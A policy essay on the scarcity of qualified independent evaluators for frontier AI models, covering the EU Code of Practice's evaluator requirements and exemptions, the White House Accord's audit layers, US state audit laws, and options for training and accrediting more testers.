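Automation reduces the need for routine expert work, but new rules and pledges are increasing the demand for outside testers. If too few are available, a developer has to delay its model's release, accept a tester who is less qualified or less independent, or release the model without an outside test. The wording of the rule largely determines which of these happens.

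### What the EU Code requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

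The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires their developers to assess four risks, including CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Appendix 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for these risks, in addition to the developer's own staff.

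To be adequately qualified, evaluators need "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" as well as skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any of the developer's commercial secrets they need to see. A virologist who has never tested a model would not qualify on their own, but an evaluator can be an organisation, so a firm could combine the virologist with people who know how to test models.

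Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum number of years of experience. The preceding appendix, on evaluation teams in general, gives three indications of expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a widely used or peer-reviewed test for the risk; and three years of work in a relevant field. OpenAI is much stricter, requiring eight years for its biosafety specialist.

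An evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and can reach its conclusions freely. The definition doesn't specify how much of a firm's income can come from one developer. A firm with no other client is clearly dependent, and a professor who earns a few thousand dollars from a test clearly isn't, but a firm that gets a third of its income from OpenAI is harder to classify.

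The Code also calls for deeper testing than outsiders can usually do. Developers must give evaluators adequate time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, and Irregular usually has two or three days. Evaluators should also get a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate.

Longer tests take up more of the available testers' time. As a rough example, suppose ten developers each release three models a year that need an outside biology test. A team that spends 20 business days on each model and works 240 days a year can test 12 models, so 30 models would need three teams working almost all year. Biology and cyber could probably supply that many teams, but releases tend to cluster. If six of the 30 models came out in the same month, three teams could test only half of them on time.

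The chapter's lead drafters assumed that its obligations would cover only 5 to 15 developers. In a later statement, they warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. If 300 models a year needed the same test, the field would need 25 teams. The drafters urged the Commission to limit the obligations to the most advanced models, which would also save scarce testers for the models where testing matters most.

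### The two exemptions

A developer does not need an outside test if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Its scores on up-to-date benchmarks for general ability and for the particular risk must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

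This exemption is sensible because it saves specialists from retesting a model that has barely changed. But it relies heavily on benchmarks. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, had already reached a benchmark's ceiling, its successor could be much more capable without scoring higher, and the developer would have to detect the difference another way. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for such uncertainty, but leaves its size to the developer.

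The other exemption lets a developer release a model without an outside test if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also consider the "potential additional uncertainty" when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

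A developer could make its search fail without openly refusing to hire anyone. Suppose Heron's company publishes a call for chemistry evaluators with a low fee, a fixed start date and a clause that lets the company block publication. Two qualified firms reply, but one is busy that month and the other refuses the publication clause. The company has followed the Code's example of a search, yet it would have found a tester if it had offered a later date or dropped the clause.

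Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum fee and gives evaluators no right to publish. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for records of a developer's key decisions about risk, so it could examine the terms offered in a failed search for evaluators and ask the firms that replied why they turned the work down. If it also published the number of failed searches in each field, it would provide some of the first direct evidence of where testers are scarce.

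### The dispute over making outside tests compulsory

Both sides in the drafting dispute agreed that qualified testers were scarce. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that expert outside assessors "are few" and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether their tests were valid. It noted that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and argued that compulsory outside tests would use up limited resources without a clear benefit.

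The paper recommended that the Code encourage an outside test before release only if three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The largest developers would seldom need an outside test under these conditions, because they can usually hire the expertise. The second condition makes outside testing only a way to supply expertise the developer lacks, not a check on the developer.

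*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Code should require outside tests by default and exempt only developers that couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. New testing organisations would then be assured of a market, and their growth would lower costs and increase capacity. The paper compared this with the EU's rules for very large online platforms, which require outside scrutiny every year even though the field of assessors is young.

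The final text's period of 20 business days, or four weeks, is close to their proposal. Industry got part of what it wanted through the exemption for similarly safe models. The industry paper had also opposed requiring detailed credentials such as a PhD, arguing that they favour one kind of assessor. The final text kept the PhD, but as one of several indications of expertise.

Whether compulsory testing creates more testers depends on why there are too few. Steady demand could persuade a cybersecurity firm to set up an AI testing team, but it would do much less to expand testing for nuclear risks, where the main obstacle is permission. The search exemption also makes demand less certain. If developers can release models after failing to find a tester, an investor can't be sure that they will hire a new testing firm.

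### The AI Office's work on qualifications

In June 2026 the AI Office began to work out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively planned for 15 July, on the requirements for outside organisations that developers hire. The AI Office intended to use their opinions to develop these requirements.

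Applicants had nine days to respond. The AI Office would choose them for their experience in evaluating advanced models, their record of influential work on AI governance, or both. Members of its existing Network of Evaluators could submit a shorter application. These criteria favour people who already test models. They know best what a good test needs, but they also stand to benefit from standards they already meet. A chemist with 20 years of experience in defence against chemical weapons but none in AI would have had little chance of an invitation, although such people could best define "significant domain expertise" in chemistry.

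The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission may itself appoint to evaluate models. An organisation such as SecureBio, which works for both developers and the Commission, could therefore face different standards for similar work.

### The White House Accord and American laws

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

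The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor, but it doesn't require the auditor to know anything about them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the Accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

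On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form the internal teams by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Six companies therefore had four weeks to find auditors, about as long as the search in the EU's example. A firm that audits data security could probably start that quickly. It could check that Heron's developer ran its biological tests, kept the records and fixed the problems it found, but it couldn't tell whether the tests measured the right things. Desai similarly distinguished technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Technical evaluators may not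 know virology, so an audit of weapons testing may need a third kind of expert.

So the Accord could increase the number of auditors without increasing the number of specialists who examine weapons risk. It could even reduce the number available to outsiders if companies hire specialists from testing firms for their new internal teams. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, warned that without rules for auditors, those who don't do the work properly could undercut those who do.

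American states have gone further than the federal government. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. In November, Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating a stricter bill, which would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. For five leading developers, that would mean about 15 evaluations a year in total.

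Irwin concluded that too few people have the skills to staff a system as demanding as the Massachusetts one. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but thought a concerted effort could make it work. A fixed timetable lets developers book scarce specialists months ahead instead of competing for them before each release.

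Legislators must also decide what happens when a test isn't finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government institute, to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore ensure testing only if CAISI had enough staff to keep pace with every major release. The EU's search exemption has a similar weakness, since a shortage of testers also makes that rule easier to satisfy.

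Legislators could reverse this by blocking a model's release until someone has tested it. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for training and offer testers better terms. But a few testing firms could hold up every release, and a developer in a field with no available testers might wait months because of a shortage it couldn't fix. As a compromise, legislators could let the developer release the model with the safeguards that a bad test result would have required. The developer would avoid an indefinite delay but still have a reason to find a tester.

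### How strict should the standard be?

Neither the strictest nor the loosest standard for testers works best, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 chemists are willing to test models. Four are excellent, each with a 60% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability during a test. Eight are good, with a 30% chance each, and 28 are weak, with a 5% chance each. Four developers release models in the same month, each chemist can test at most one, and the chemists' chances are independent.

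| Standard | Chemists who qualify | Panel each developer hires | Chance that the panel finds the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | One excellent | 60% |
| Middle | 12 | One excellent, two good | 80% |
| Loose | 40 | Possibly three weak | 14% |

The middle standard does best here because two good chemists add more than the developer loses by admitting them. If only one developer released a model that month, it could hire all four excellent chemists and have a 97% chance of finding the ability, so the strict standard would do no harm. The right standard therefore depends on both how many models need testing at once and what an ideal tester would know.

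A loose standard for testers' qualifications fails because developers choose their own testers. A developer that wanted to avoid bad findings, or just to save money, could hire three weak chemists and still report an independent test. If a regulator assigned the panels and gave each developer an excellent chemist, letting weaker chemists qualify would do much less harm. They might raise more false alarms, but they couldn't erase the excellent chemist's findings. A regulator that can't assign testers has more reason to set a high minimum qualification.

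Requirements for experience and independence can also conflict. The EU Code requires evaluators to have experience testing models, and much of that experience comes from working for developers or being paid by them. A ban on anyone with past ties to any AI developer would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators. The Code avoids this by requiring only that evaluators be independent of the developer whose model they test. A former Anthropic employee could therefore test OpenAI's models, if OpenAI were willing to give access to someone from a rival.

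A regulator could also set different standards for members of the same team. The person who leads the test and signs the report would need to be fully independent and experienced in evaluation. A chemist who had recently consulted for the developer could still explain technical points and help grade answers, as long as the report disclosed the tie and someone else made the final judgment. This would let the test use scarce expertise, though the leader would need to know enough chemistry to notice if the consultant was playing down a problem.

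### Ways to find and train more testers

The quickest measures mostly move existing specialists into testing, while the slower ones train new testers. The times below are rough estimates of how long each measure would take to add useful capacity.

| Measure | Shortage it addresses | Time to help |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and faster hiring | Qualified people choose other work | 1–6 months |
| Secondments from government or universities | Employers or security rules keep people away | 3–12 months |
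| Shared rosters | Developers can't find people, or all ask the same ones | 3–6 months |
| Training domain scientists in model testing | Specialists lack elicitation and evaluation skills | 3–12 months |
| Fellowships | Newcomers have no route into the work | 1–2 years |
| Accreditation | Clients can't tell who is qualified | 1–3 years |
| Training new domain specialists | Too few people know the field | 5–10 years or more |

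The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The drafters of the EU chapter credited this success to technical salaries that were unusually high for government, a much faster hiring process and recruiters who approached candidates directly, even travelling to California. They wanted the Commission to copy these methods and enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Such hiring strengthens outside testing by moving experts out of the companies.

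American proposals would also increase funding for government testing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI as part of a set of proposals on AI that automates AI research. If CAISI spent a tenth of that on weapons and cyber specialists, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, it could employ 21. That would be a large addition in chemistry or nuclear work, where developers' panels have often had two or three people, or none.

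Secondments would help most in nuclear work and the rarest chemistry, because the specialists in those fields already work for governments. A national laboratory could lend a cleared specialist to a government institute for three months, and the specialist would keep both their job and their clearance. Someone would have to pay for a replacement or accept a delay in the laboratory's work. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that they were writing a bill under which the government would do some of the testing while private organisations built up their capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry.

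A shared roster is cheap, but it only helps developers find people who are already available. The AI Office has the beginnings of one in its Network of Evaluators, whose members took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025 and agreed to join. A more useful roster would record each person's specialities, clearances, conflicts of interest and free weeks. Because it would identify people with dangerous knowledge, the organiser would have to protect it well.

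Developers may share a testing body rather than just a roster. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. One staff of specialists could then serve several developers and keep working between releases. But if the companies also controlled the body's budget, it would have the same conflict of interest as a firm they hired directly, and there would be fewer rival testers to catch its mistakes.

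Training scientists who already know biology or chemistry is probably the best way to add testers within a year. A course could teach them to prompt a model well, recognise when it is refusing or underperforming, and grade answers consistently. It could use published models and harmless problems, so most of it would need no special access. The 57 virologists who helped develop SecureBio's test and the 67 experts who graded plans for Amazon and Nemesys Insights are the obvious first students, because they have already done some of this work. If half of these 124 people took the course and half of those went on to test models, the field would gain about 31 testers.

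Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, already teaches courses that cover some of the skills independent auditors need. Lawyers with this training could check whether a company followed its safety policy, but they would still need a scientist to judge the weapons tests.

Fellowships attract far more applicants than they can take. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a public policy programme whose projects include better evaluation of models for government use and stronger biosecurity. The programme doesn't train testers, and its applicants can't be assumed to be potential virologists, but their number suggests that a lack of interest isn't the main obstacle. A similar programme that paid 30 laboratory scientists to spend six months in testing organisations could produce useful testers soon after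 it ended. The main limit would be supervision, because experienced testers would have to teach the fellows while developers also wanted the testers' help.

Accreditation takes longer because people have to agree on a standard and then examine the candidates. The accounting profession has begun work on AI in general. Desai describes a service offered jointly by its association, the AICPA, and an organisation called AIUC. The service combines an established audit of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents every three months. It certifies companies' products rather than the people who test them, and it isn't designed for weapons risk.

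An accreditation scheme for weapons testers could borrow from the OPCW, which requires chemical laboratories to pass repeated practical tests. Examiners could give candidates a model with a known weakness or a harmless hidden ability and see whether they found it within a week. The result would be better evidence of skill than a PhD, and good testers without a PhD could qualify. Accreditation would also help developers trust new firms instead of returning to the few they know.

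Any such certificate would have to expire quickly. Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Someone who passed an exam on a 2026 chatbot might be poorly prepared to test a team of agents in 2028. Examiners would have to update the test every year or so, and most of the people able to write it are the same people developers want to hire as testers.
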